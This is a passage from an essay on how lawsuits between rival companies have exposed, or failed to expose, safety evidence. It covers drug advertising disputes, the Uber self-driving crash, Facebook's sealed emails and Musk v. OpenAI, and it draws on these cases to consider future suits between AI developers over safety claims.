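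Judges sometimes side with the company being sued. American Home Products, the maker of Advil, also sued over claims that Aleve, another painkiller, lasted longer. The judge refused a preliminary injunction because he found that three 12-hour studies all pointed to longer relief from Aleve, according to The Tan Sheet's *Aleve data vs. Advil shows "trend" toward longer action* (1995). Without those studies, American Home Products might have blocked a claim that was probably true.

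### Listerine against dental floss

In June 2004, Pfizer began telling consumers that clinical studies had proved its mouthwash, Listerine, "as effective as floss" against plaque and gingivitis, a mild gum disease. McNeil-PPC, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary and the leading seller of floss, sued Pfizer that September.

Pfizer had paid for two six-month trials of nearly identical design, which started with 319 and 362 people with mild to moderate gingivitis. Everyone brushed their teeth. Researchers randomly assigned participants to also rinse with Listerine twice a day, floss once a day, or use a placebo rinse as a control. In both trials, the researchers concluded that Listerine was at least as good as floss at reducing gingivitis between the teeth.

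The trials' weakness was the flossing group, whose members had a lesson at the start and then flossed at home without supervision. Some had rarely or never flossed before. On some measures the group's results were better at three months than at six, which suggests that their technique got worse. The researchers required Listerine users to use at least 80% of the prescribed amount, but kept some flossers who had used only 50% to 60% of the expected floss. Chin concluded that the trials proved only that Listerine worked as well as "improperly-used floss". The researchers also excluded people with severe gum disease, whom Pfizer's advertisements did not exclude.

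Pfizer answered that this is how people floss in real life. That is a reasonable point, and a trial of ordinary behaviour can be more useful to a dentist than one of perfect behaviour, but Pfizer's advertising made a much broader claim.

McNeil-PPC also argued that the campaign implied people could stop flossing. In its surveys, 50% of people who watched the commercial and 45% of those who saw the bottle's label took away that message. The researchers subtracted the 19% who believed it without remembering the commercial, leaving 31% and 26%. Pfizer's own expert found that 49% of viewers believed Listerine gave all the benefits of flossing.

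Evidence from discovery supported the surveys. Pfizer's staff had reported from one convention that about 85% of dental professionals expected patients to "get the wrong idea". Pfizer had assured dentists for two years that Listerine could not replace floss, but then argued in court that it could. Chin called the reversal "highly troubling".

The American Dental Association had reviewed and approved Pfizer's claim, although some of its own consultants objected that the flossers had not flossed properly. Judge Chin read those objections, held a five-day hearing, and decided that the association was "simply wrong". He ruled in January 2005, a little over three months after McNeil-PPC sued, and found that the advertisements posed a public health risk. Pfizer had to change its commercials and shop displays and remove stickers from bottles, according to Pink Sheet's *Listerine ad response*.

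This suit went about as well as a competitor suit can. The plaintiff had the expertise and the money, the judge examined the trials closely, and the order came quickly. But when a consumer tried to bring a class action over the same advertisements, a New York court refused to let her represent other buyers, partly because she couldn't remember a specific Listerine advertisement (Tushnet, 2005, *New mission, new false advertising case*).

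Even so, McNeil-PPC acted only when its sales were under threat. It had known since autumn 2002 that Pfizer was making the same claim to dentists, but it did not complain until Pfizer took the claim to consumers. Judge Chin may also have been too confident about the science. Pfizer's lawyers had called it a myth that flossing prevents tooth decay and advanced gum disease. Chin rejected this, relying partly on a 1970s study of 88 children in which dental assistants flossed half of each child's mouth. In 2016 the Associated Press reported that the evidence for flossing was weak.

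### OxyContin's missing evidence

Purdue Pharma's dispute with Endo was a patent case, but it exposed a more serious gap in evidence than either of the advertising cases. In 2000 Endo asked the FDA for permission to sell a generic version of OxyContin, Purdue's slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. Under US law, a generic company can tell the FDA that the patents on a drug are invalid or that its own version does not infringe them, and the patent owner can then sue, as Purdue did. Endo defended itself partly by arguing that Purdue had misled the patent office, which can make a patent unenforceable.

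The argument was about doses, which doctors have to adjust for each patient until an opioid controls the pain without unacceptable side effects. Purdue stated in its patents that the inventors had "surprisingly discovered" that OxyContin controlled pain in about 90% of patients with doses between 10 and 40 milligrams, a four-fold range. Other opioids needed an eight-fold range. A narrower range should help doctors find the right dose sooner, which Purdue told the patent office was of "extreme clinical importance".

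At the trial in June 2003, Robert Kaiko, a Purdue scientist and one of the inventors, admitted that he had "no scientific proof" of the narrower range when Purdue applied for the patent. He called it an insight based on what he knew about how the body absorbs oxycodone and morphine. Internal memos also suggested that Purdue lacked proof. In 1993, nearly a year after Purdue first told the patent office about its discovery, Kaiko wrote only that one "would expect" a narrower range. When he called OxyContin the easiest strong, long-acting painkiller to adjust, a senior colleague replied that this was "a theory-not yet proven".

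In *Purdue Pharma L.P. v. Endo Pharmaceuticals Inc.* (2004), Judge Sidney Stein ruled that Endo's drug would infringe Purdue's patents, but that Purdue could not enforce them because it had deliberately misled the patent office. The federal appeals court for patent cases upheld the ruling in June 2005 (Mondaq, *Federal Circuit Finds Inequitable Conduct Based on a Pattern of Misdirected Statements*). The decision allowed Endo to sell generic OxyContin, according to Meland's *Federal Circuit Slams Purdue With Inequitable Conduct Finding In OxyContent Patent Suit* (2005).

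Purdue asked the court to reconsider, with support from drug and biotechnology trade associations, a congressman and several law professors. In February 2006 the same three judges withdrew their decision (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, *Purdue Pharma v. Endo Pharmaceuticals*). In their new opinion, they still found that Purdue had left out something the patent office would have wanted to know, but they considered the omission less serious because Purdue had only implied, never stated, that it had clinical results (Plager, 2006, *Purdue Pharma L.P. v. Endo Pharmaceuticals Inc.*).

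The judges also thought that Stein had misread the memos. Most of them were about a different claim, that OxyContin was the easiest such painkiller to adjust, which Purdue wanted the FDA to allow on the label. The FDA demands much more proof than the patent office, so doubts about satisfying the FDA were weak evidence that Purdue meant to deceive the patent office. The court sent the case back for Stein to reconsider. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported Purdue, said that a generic competitor had nearly ruined an innovative company over "largely trivial flaws".

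The finding of deception therefore no longer stood, but Purdue never disputed that it had no clinical evidence for the four-fold range when it made the claim. That mattered because, for a doctor in the 1990s, an untested prediction was very different from a clinical result. The claim may still have been right, since Stein accepted prescribing data from 1996 to 2001 as evidence that OxyContin did control most patients' pain within that range.

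It is unclear whether any health regulator acted on this evidence. The best-known federal case against Purdue from those years ended in 2007, when an affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin. That case was about claims that the drug was less addictive and less prone to abuse than other opioids, not about its range of doses. Purdue's staff already doubted they could convince the FDA that doses were easy to adjust, so the agency's standards were probably a stronger check on that claim than the lawsuit was.

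Endo had no reason to look for evidence that OxyContin was dangerous, because it wanted to sell a copy of the drug and such evidence would have hurt its own product too. It needed to show only that Purdue had misled the patent office, so its lawyers focused on that. The public learned a valuable new fact about dosing but little about addiction, and many of Purdue's records from other lawsuits stayed under seal for years.

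### Lawsuits that led other people to act

A lawsuit can matter because of what a participant does afterwards. Theranos, a company that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, sued the inventor Richard Fuisz and his sons in 2011. It accused them of using its confidential information to obtain a competing patent. The case was not about whether the blood tests worked, and Fuisz did not sell tests. He settled during the trial in 2014 and gave up the patent.

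But the fight convinced Fuisz that Theranos was hiding something. He told a medical blogger, who tipped off John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal. Former employees then supplied much of the evidence that the tests were unreliable, as Carreyrou recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018). His first article appeared in October 2015. Regulators imposed sanctions the next year, and a jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of fraud in 2022.

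The lawsuit deserves some credit for this because it gave an angry and persistent man a reason to study the company, not because discovery worked well. He might have had no such reason if Theranos had left him alone. A system of oversight is hard to build on such luck, and a settlement that required him to keep quiet might have prevented this outcome.

Another drug company, Retrophin, sued Questcor in January 2014. Questcor sold Acthar, a treatment for a rare seizure disorder in infants. Acthar's price had risen from about $40 a vial in 2001 to tens of thousands of dollars. In 2013 Questcor outbid Retrophin for the US rights to Synacthen, a similar drug. Retrophin claimed that Questcor had bought the rights to keep a competitor off the market. The two companies settled in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission and five states made much the same accusation in January 2017, and Questcor and its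 new owner, Mallinckrodt, agreed to pay $100 million and license Synacthen to another company.

Here a regulator did act on conduct that a rival, Retrophin, had already challenged in court. It did so even though Retrophin's chief executive, Martin Shkreli, was an unappealing advocate who soon became notorious for raising the price of a different drug. The commission might well have investigated without the lawsuit. The case also concerned price, not safety. Retrophin had lost a chance to sell a drug, so it had a clear financial injury and a matching antitrust claim. A company that only knows its rival's product is dangerous may have no such injury or claim.

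The main documents about Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, came out through lawsuits by injured patients. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after one of its own trials found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes, and thousands of people sued. In December 2005 the New England Journal of Medicine published a warning about an article on a major Vioxx trial that it had published five years earlier, because a memo from the litigation showed that some of the article's authors had known about three heart attacks it left out. In 2008 Joseph Ross and colleagues used Merck's court records to describe how company employees had drafted papers that later appeared under academics' names. Their account was published in the medical journal JAMA.

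Pfizer sold Celebrex, the main competitor to Merck's Vioxx, and had the scientists and lawyers to investigate Vioxx. But Celebrex belonged to the same class of drugs, so a suit about heart risks could have frightened Pfizer's own customers. The patients who sued Merck had no product to protect, and they had to prove that Vioxx caused their injuries and that Merck knew about the danger. Their lawyers therefore asked for the records that mattered most for safety.

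### A benchmark for AI dashcams

The AI case closest to the drug suits comes from trucking. Samsara and Motive sell cameras that use AI to detect unsafe driving and alert the driver. In 2023 Motive publicised what it described as an independent benchmark, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran on a test track. Motive's camera alerted drivers to unsafe behaviour 86% of the time and Samsara's did so 21% of the time, according to the press release quoted in FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive's marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case*.

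Samsara sued Motive in federal court on January 24, 2024, for patent infringement and false advertising, among other things, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Samsara Suit Alleges Patent Infringement by Motive* (2024). Samsara said its camera detected none of the unbelted drivers in a study because the testers had not properly enabled its seatbelt alert. Motive said it had invited Samsara to take part and Samsara had declined. Samsara said it did not know about the study until the results came out, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Motive then sued Samsara for patent infringement and false advertising.

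In its complaint about the seatbelt alert, Samsara argued, like the plaintiff in the flosser case, that the test had misused its product and that the defendant had then presented the result as a fair comparison. Judges who can assess a dental trial can probably assess a benchmark too, at least when the task is as concrete as detecting whether a driver is wearing a seatbelt.

The false-advertising claims went to private arbitration. After hearings in August 2025, the arbitrator issued a sealed decision in February 2026, and Samsara told investors in March that it had won $30.3 million. Motive took the study off its website. Its product page now carries a notice that an arbitrator found the claims of three-to-four-fold superiority "literally false in violation of the Lanham Act", as Fleet Maintenance's *Latest in Motive vs. Samsara legal saga* reports. The notice also covers a second benchmark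 by the research firm Strategy Analytics.

Customers now know not to trust the comparison. But the decision is sealed, so they can't read why the arbitrator rejected it or how well either camera detects unsafe driving. By contrast, anyone can read Chin's opinion about Listerine and see what was wrong with the trials. The trade magazine Fleet Maintenance had questioned the study before the ruling, according to FleetOwner's *Both Motive and Samsara share wins and losses in ongoing legal battle*. The ruling gave those doubts legal weight, but it came about two years after the suit was filed, and Motive was still citing the study in a share-offering document in December 2025.

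The companies are still suing each other, though only some of the litigation concerns whether the cameras work. When the award became public, Samsara had a separate trade secrets case pending in a California state court, and Motive had its own false-advertising and intellectual property case in federal court, according to Transport Topics' *Motive Faces $30M Arbitration Loss but Wins ITC Patent Case*. Bloomberg Government's *Samsara Adds Claims to Motive Safety Patent Dispute* (2026) reports that Samsara filed another patent complaint in Texas in June 2026.

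### Why leading AI developers have not done the same

No developer of the most advanced general-purpose AI models appears to have sued another over a claim about safety. Musk's case against OpenAI originally included a false-advertising claim, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that claim long before the trial. The drug cases suggest several reasons for the lack of such lawsuits.

Many statements about AI safety are too vague to be false. No test could refute a developer's claim that it takes safety seriously or builds responsibly. Even in the painkiller case, Conner let McNeil keep its claim that Tylenol had a superior overall "safety profile", because it was either true or acceptable exaggeration. More precise statements tend to appear in technical reports, which a developer could argue are not commercial advertising.

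Lost sales would also be hard to prove. Floss and mouthwash compete for people who dislike flossing, and McNeil-PPC could show that sales of some of its flossing devices fell after the mouthwash campaign began. But people choose an AI model for its abilities, its price or the software it comes with, so a plaintiff would have to show that customers left because they believed a false statement about safety. That may become easier as hospitals and banks buy more AI, since they ask suppliers about risk and keep records of the answers.

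Fear of retaliation is probably at least as important, and it can keep rivals quiet about practices they share. American Home Products started the painkiller case and ended up with three violations of its own, and Motive responded to Samsara's suit by suing Samsara.

A developer can also avoid this kind of suit by publishing nothing about its tests. The Lanham Act punishes false statements and some misleading omissions, but it doesn't require anyone to run a safety test or report the result. When the plaintiff wins, the court usually orders the defendant to change the advertisement, not the product. Pfizer, for example, had to stop comparing Listerine with floss but could keep selling the same mouthwash.

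The first such suit between leading AI developers will probably look like Samsara's, with one company advertising a benchmark in which its model beats a named competitor's on safety. The advertisement would damage the competitor's reputation and perhaps lose it customers. Because the advertiser relied on a test, the competitor would only need to show that the test was unreliable. It would have good reason to demand the test's design, the raw results and any earlier runs the advertiser left out, all of which a safety researcher would also want to see.

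## Safety facts in earlier technology lawsuits: Waymo v. Uber and Six4Three v. Facebook

In a false advertising suit, a judge may have to decide whether a product is as safe as its maker claims. Most lawsuits between technology companies are about something else, such as stolen designs or a broken contract, and the public learns about safety only if the evidence happens to include it. Two lawsuits from the 2010s tested how well such suits inform the public about safety. Waymo sued Uber over self-driving car technology, and they settled about five weeks before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In Six4Three v. Facebook, a small app developer obtained a large collection of Facebook's internal emails.

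### The downloaded files

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and later became a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Anthony Levandowski, one of the project's leading engineers, left in January 2016 and co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought the same year. Waymo sued Uber on February 23, 2017. It alleged that Levandowski had taken 14,000 files and Uber was using Waymo's designs for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

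The judge, William Alsup, ordered fast-track discovery within a month. On May 11 he told Uber to use all its authority to get the files back. The same day, his *Order of Referral to United States Attorney* (2017) referred the case to federal prosecutors to investigate possible theft, but took no position on whether they should charge anyone. Lawyers quoted in Fox Business' *Uber's Driverless Cars Are Clouded by Possible Federal Probe* said such a referral had little or no precedent in a civil trade secret case. Uber fired Levandowski that month.

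Prosecutors charged Levandowski in 2019. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft in 2020, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Officials had therefore acted on evidence from a private lawsuit, although it concerned theft rather than danger to the public.

Waymo's lawyers had to fight for much of that evidence. Before buying Otto, Uber had hired an investigations firm, Stroz Friedberg, to check whether Otto's staff had kept files from former employers. Waymo received the firm's material only after an appeals court rejected Levandowski's objections in September 2017. Two weeks later Uber reported that it had just found about 15,000 of Levandowski's emails and 85 gigabytes of other documents, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re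 Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018). Uber let Waymo inspect its facilities and lidar designs eleven times.

Alsup concluded that Uber had expected a lawsuit from Waymo since January 2016. He wrote that Uber and Otto had carefully built a set of legal privileges to keep the purchase and the Stroz investigation secret. Zambrano theorizes that companies behave better when they expect a hostile lawyer to read their records. Uber did investigate Otto's staff because it feared a lawsuit, but it also worked hard to keep the results secret.

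### The Jacobs letter

On November 22, 2017, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start, Alsup received a letter from the U.S. Attorney's office. Prosecutors had interviewed Richard Jacobs, a former Uber security manager. In May, his lawyer had sent Uber a 37-page document accusing it of hacking competitors, following their executives, planting undercover agents among taxi drivers and using self-deleting messages to keep evidence out of lawsuits. Alsup wrote that nobody had mentioned Jacobs in the Waymo case "despite months of grueling discovery."

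Uber's chief executive, its general counsel, a board committee and the law firm WilmerHale had all already seen the letter, and Uber had sent it to federal prosecutors in June, according to Transport Topics' *Uber’s Well-Paid ‘Whistle Blower’ Slammed by In-House Lawyer*. Uber had also paid Jacobs $4.5 million to settle his claims. Angela Padilla, an Uber lawyer, called the accusations mostly meritless and said that fighting them could have cost $10 million. Alsup was unconvinced and told her that "people don't pay that kind of money for B.S." Padilla admitted that she should have passed the letter to the lawyers handling the Waymo case.

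According to Gizmodo, Jacobs testified that the letter's passage accusing Uber of stealing Waymo's trade secrets was untrue, and that he had had only 20 minutes to read the letter before his lawyer sent it. He stood by other claims, including those about surveillance of competitors. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become Uber's chief executive in August 2017, confirmed that employees had used disappearing messages and said he had told them in September to stop.

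Waymo's demands for documents had therefore failed to produce the most sensational evidence in the case, the Jacobs letter. It came from Jacobs, an unhappy former Uber employee, by way of prosecutors, who asked Alsup not to publish it, but he did. The lawsuit still helped make the letter public, because it gave a judge a reason to read it and the power to release it. Jacobs had agreed not to criticise Uber in public.

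The trial opened on February 5, 2018, and the companies settled four days later. Uber gave Waymo about 0.34% of its shares, then worth roughly $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its self-driving cars. The announced terms did not cover how Uber tested those cars on public roads.

### Uber's hidden data breach

The day before Alsup heard about Jacobs, Uber's new chief executive, Khosrowshahi, disclosed a separate data breach in *2016 Data Security Incident* (2017). In late 2016, two outsiders had copied information about 57 million passengers and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers. Uber had paid the hackers $100,000 and told neither the victims nor the authorities.

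An investigation ordered by Uber's board had uncovered the breach. Reuters reported that the board was examining the conduct of Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, and his team. Insurance Journal's *Uber Paid Hackers to Hide Breach of 50 Million Customer, Driver Records* (2017) reports that an outside law firm conducted the investigation. WilmerHale lawyers interviewed Sullivan about the breach in late September 2017, one of them later testified at a trial covered by Courthouse News.

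Waymo's lawsuit probably contributed little to the discovery of the breach. Gizmodo reported that the Jacobs letter led two board committees to start an investigation, also by WilmerHale. This may well be the investigation that found the breach, since the law firm, the security team and the months all match. But Jacobs's lawyer wrote the letter because of a dispute over Jacobs's departure, not in response to a request from Waymo. Waymo's lawyers did not know about the letter, so they could not have pressed Uber's board to investigate it. The lawsuit may have made directors more worried about the security team, but there is no direct evidence of that.

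A regulator had also missed the breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been investigating Uber's data security since 2015 and had ordered it to report any breach, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement*. FTC lawyers questioned Sullivan under oath in November 2016, about ten days before the hackers contacted him. The FTC's legal power to demand information was much less useful because the people who knew about the breach hid it.

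After Uber disclosed the breach it had hidden, it paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and agreed to ten years of independent security assessments. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing justice and concealing a felony, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict (McKeown, 2025, *Order and Amended Opinion*). Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States*).

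### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, explained what went wrong in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

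The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and its classification of her kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each change, the software stopped using its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber's design allowed. In that situation, the system did not brake hard at all and relied on the human operator to act.

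The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system turned it off whenever the computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

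The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Uber banned operators from using phones and caught 18 of them doing so between April 2017 and February 2018, but managers rarely checked the cameras inside the cars unless somebody had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise still used two, according to Fortune (2019).

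Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager who worked on test operations, emailed the heads of the programme and several lawyers and executives, according to Gizmodo. He told them to build "a culture rooted in safety" and warned that the cars were often in accidents that caused damage, Fortune (2018) reported. Smart Cities Dive reports that he also complained of poorly trained operators and of accidents that nobody promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk. The public learned of the email that December, when The Information, a technology news site, published it.

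Miller's description may make the accidents sound worse than the record shows. Uber's files listed 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode over the previous year and a half, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. However, the NTSB's findings strongly supported his complaints about safety culture and operators' behaviour.

### What a year of discovery missed

By the time of the crash, Waymo's lawyers had spent about a year going through Uber's records. The public had learned about deleted text messages, destroyed computer discs and the payment to Jacobs. Some of the released messages showed that Levandowski saw self-driving cars as a race Uber had to win, which suggests the company was in a hurry. If Waymo's lawyers also learned that the programme had no safety plan, or that managers seldom checked on operators, they gave the public no useful warning.

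The legal claim explains most of this gap. In a trade secret case, the plaintiff must show that it had valuable secret information and that the defendant improperly took, disclosed or used it. Waymo had narrowed its case to eight alleged secrets. Its lawyers needed to know where the files went, who had seen them and whether Uber's designs matched Waymo's. The number of people in each test car was irrelevant to those questions, and an expert who came to inspect a lidar had no reason to ask about it.

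Alsup also kept the trial narrow. He wrote in his January 2018 order that the central issue was whether Uber had taken trade secrets, "not whether or not Uber is an evil corporation." He let Waymo tell jurors about the disappearing messages, which might explain why Waymo had found so little direct proof. But he excluded evidence that Uber spied on other competitors, because it was only distantly related to Waymo's claims and would unfairly turn the jury against Uber. Evidence of careless road testing would have been even less relevant. This is a sensible way to run a trial, but it means a good judge will often exclude the evidence a safety regulator would most want.

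Timing was another problem. Uber switched to single operators in late 2017, when much of the discovery was over. Miller wrote his email a month after the settlement, so even a plaintiff with a strong interest in safety would have missed it. But Uber probably lacked a safety division and a formal safety plan throughout the lawsuit, and a few questions to the right manager would have revealed that.

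Waymo might not have wanted to ask about the dangers of Uber's test cars, because it was testing its own cars on public roads in Arizona and a campaign about those dangers could have hurt both companies. After the crash, Waymo's chief executive said he was confident that his company's technology would have handled the situation. The comparison was good publicity at that point, but a year earlier it might have frightened people who had not thought much about self-driving cars.

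The NTSB could ask broader questions because it was not trying to prove a claim. Under its rules, its investigations have "no formal issues and no adverse parties," so investigators could examine the software, the operator and how managers ran the programme. But the investigation began only after somebody had died. The lawsuit is most fairly compared with oversight by officials who could have acted earlier, and the NTSB found that Arizona's transport department had supervised the testing poorly.

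Some of the warning signs had been public for months. According to Fortune (2018), San Francisco's regulators stopped Uber's tests there after an incident at a red light, but Arizona's officials did nothing similar, and even after Herzberg's death they said they had no plans to change their hands-off approach. Evidence from Waymo's lawsuit might not have persuaded them to act either.

The clearest safety improvements came after the crash. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on during tests and rewrote its own software. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

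### Facebook's sealed emails

Six4Three made an app that let people search their Facebook friends' photos for swimsuit pictures. The app depended on data about users' friends, which Facebook stopped giving to most developers in 2015. Six4Three sued in a California state court that year, arguing that Facebook had broken its promises to developers.

Six4Three was hardly a rival to Facebook, so its suit was at most similar to one between competitors. But it also accused Facebook of using access to data to reward partners and weaken potential competitors. That gave Six4Three's lawyers a reason to demand emails in which Facebook executives discussed who should get people's personal information. Unlike operator training in the Waymo case, the handling of user data was close to the centre of the dispute.

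Six4Three, a small company, got the emails through discovery, and the court in San Mateo sealed them. Six4Three and several media organisations had long wanted the files made public, according to WDEF's *Parliament seizes Facebook docs that American court ordered sealed*. If nobody else had intervened, only Six4Three and its lawyers would have learned about Facebook's practices through discovery.

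Damian Collins wanted the same information. He chaired a British parliamentary committee investigating disinformation and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had repeatedly refused to answer the committee's questions in person. In November 2018, Collins learned that Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, was in London on business, and sent a letter to his hotel demanding the files. CNN's *Internal documents Facebook has fought to keep private obtained by UK Parliament* reports that Facebook alerted the California court and the judge tried to stop unredacted copies from getting out.

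Collins then sent Parliament's Serjeant-at-Arms, an official who enforces its orders, to bring Kramer to the House of Commons, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Kramer risked a fine or prison if he refused. Columbia Journalism Review noted that Parliament rarely uses this power and that its authority over a visiting American was questionable. Kramer later said he panicked and copied files from a folder on his laptop. Fortune (2018) reported that Collins answered Facebook's objections by citing parliamentary privilege, the legal protection for Parliament's own work. On December 5 he published more than 200 pages.

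The emails showed Facebook executives discussing how to profit from data about users' friends. According to Romm (2018), Collins said Facebook had kept "whitelisting agreements" that gave selected companies special access to data. Other emails showed staff worrying that people would object to an Android app update that collected records of their calls and texts. In another exchange, Zuckerberg approved cutting off Vine, Twitter's video app, from Facebook's data. Facebook denied trading data for advertising and said the emails lacked context, according to bit-tech's *Collins publishes Facebook document trove* (2018). The point about context was fair, because one side's lawyers had collected the files and a politician had selected them.

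Journalists had reported on both the special access and the Android call records earlier in 2018. The emails confirmed these practices and revealed little new beyond the executives' private reasoning. That reasoning can still matter to a regulator, because it is easier to prove that a company misled people when its own staff wrote down what they expected people to think.

### What officials did next

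Collins's committee relied heavily on the emails in its final report in February 2019. It concluded that Facebook had knowingly broken privacy and competition law, and asked British regulators to investigate. As a parliamentary committee, it could not convict or fine anyone, so its conclusion was not a legal finding.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over its privacy practices. The published emails may have added pressure, but the penalty would probably have come without them. The FTC had opened its investigation in March 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and could demand Facebook's records itself.

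The best evidence that the disclosure changed Facebook's conduct concerns competition. The day before Collins published the emails, Facebook dropped a rule against apps that copied its main features. In a December 2020 antitrust suit, the FTC alleged that Facebook did this because it expected public scrutiny of the documents. A judge later rejected the part of the suit based on Facebook's rules for developers, and Facebook's parent, Meta, won the rest at trial in November 2025. The threat of publication may have changed the policy before the courts could decide whether it was illegal.

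### How much Parliament added

The lawsuit supplied information that Collins had been unable to get from Facebook. He had a strong reason to publish it and the parliamentary power to do so, whereas Six4Three could not legally release it. Six4Three's lawyers had also spent years on the tedious work of finding relevant emails, which a parliamentary committee would have struggled to do.

Most of the public benefit in 2018 nevertheless came from Parliament's decision to override the court's seal. By then the suit had been running for more than three years, and the public had seen little of the emails. A trial might have revealed more, but Facebook could have settled first. In 2019 somebody leaked thousands more pages from the case to journalists, again breaking the court's rules.

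Six4Three is a poor model for regular oversight because the disclosure depended on chance. Kramer was visiting a country whose legislature was investigating Facebook, and he had the files with him. The California judge was furious about the disclosure. If foreign legislatures did this often, companies would fight harder to keep documents from their opponents, and judges might restrict access further. A better system would let a court or an agency pass safety evidence to responsible officials, so that they wouldn't have to get it from a businessman at his hotel.

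### When useful facts get out by accident

A lawsuit is most likely to reveal safety evidence when that evidence is relevant to the legal claim. Six4Three had to ask about user data to pursue its claim, while Waymo had no need to ask how Uber supervised its test drivers. An AI developer suing over stolen code is in much the same position as Waymo. It might ask about a rival's release tests if the stolen material was a testing method, but otherwise a judge could reasonably call the question irrelevant. A suit over a promise to develop AI safely would give the plaintiff much better grounds to ask about those tests.

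The evidence also has to exist in a form lawyers can find. Facebook's executives argued about data in emails that survived for years. Some of Uber's staff used messages that deleted themselves, and Uber failed to preserve hundreds of texts among Levandowski, former Uber chief executive Travis Kalanick and two other people. A company that expects to be sued can keep fewer records, but a judge may then tell the jury about the missing ones, as Uber found.

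Someone outside the dispute also has to want the facts and be able to use them. Federal prosecutors and Alsup used the Jacobs letter, and Collins used Facebook's emails. Waymo and Six4Three mainly wanted to win their cases, and Waymo had no further use for its evidence once Uber agreed to pay. No one with authority over road safety, including Arizona's officials, was seeking Uber's records.

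## What Musk v. OpenAI revealed about safety

Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning a mission to benefit humanity, which gave him better grounds for asking about safety than Waymo had in its suit against Uber. Waymo could win without asking how Uber supervised its test drivers. Musk's case has come closer than any other lawsuit between AI developers to putting a company's release decisions in front of a jury. Witnesses testified about safety reviews and disbanded safety teams, but the press had already reported most of what they said, and hardly any of the documents released early in the trial concerned safety.

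### From the first complaint to the verdict

In his first complaint, filed in early 2024, Musk said that Altman and Brockman had agreed to keep OpenAI a nonprofit that would develop technology for the public's benefit (Beaty and O'Brien, 2024). He sued again in federal court that August and added federal racketeering claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case continued (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She called it a toss-up whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust.

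Two of Musk's claims reached trial. The first, breach of charitable trust, means taking money given for a stated public purpose and using it for something else. The second, unjust enrichment, means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk dropped his fraud claims on April 25, 2026, two days before the trial began.

OpenAI disputed Musk's standing to enforce a charitable trust. State attorneys general normally police charities, and donors usually lose control of money once they give it away. Some of Musk's $38 million had also passed through other organisations. The exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) include paperwork from Vanguard Charitable and Fidelity Charitable, which manage donors' money. They also include grants to YC Org, a nonprofit that collected donations for OpenAI in its first years.

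In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk did not lose his standing by using an intermediary. She wrote that a stricter rule would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). She sent the case to a jury, including the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations, but dismissed the claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself.

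Musk said he gave to OpenAI on two conditions, that it be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Neither condition required OpenAI to test its models or hold back dangerous ones, and publishing a powerful model's code could make the model easier to misuse. So even this lawsuit concerned safety only indirectly. Musk's lawyers used safety evidence mostly to argue that OpenAI had drifted from its mission and that Altman could not be trusted to return to it.

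Musk began testifying on April 28, and on May 18 the advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The Ringer reported that he had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, but several exhibits suggested that he had known about OpenAI's plans for much longer. Altman emailed him the proposed terms for a for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote on social media that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." He told jurors that he had come to understand the change in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the evidence that he sued too late was so substantial that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

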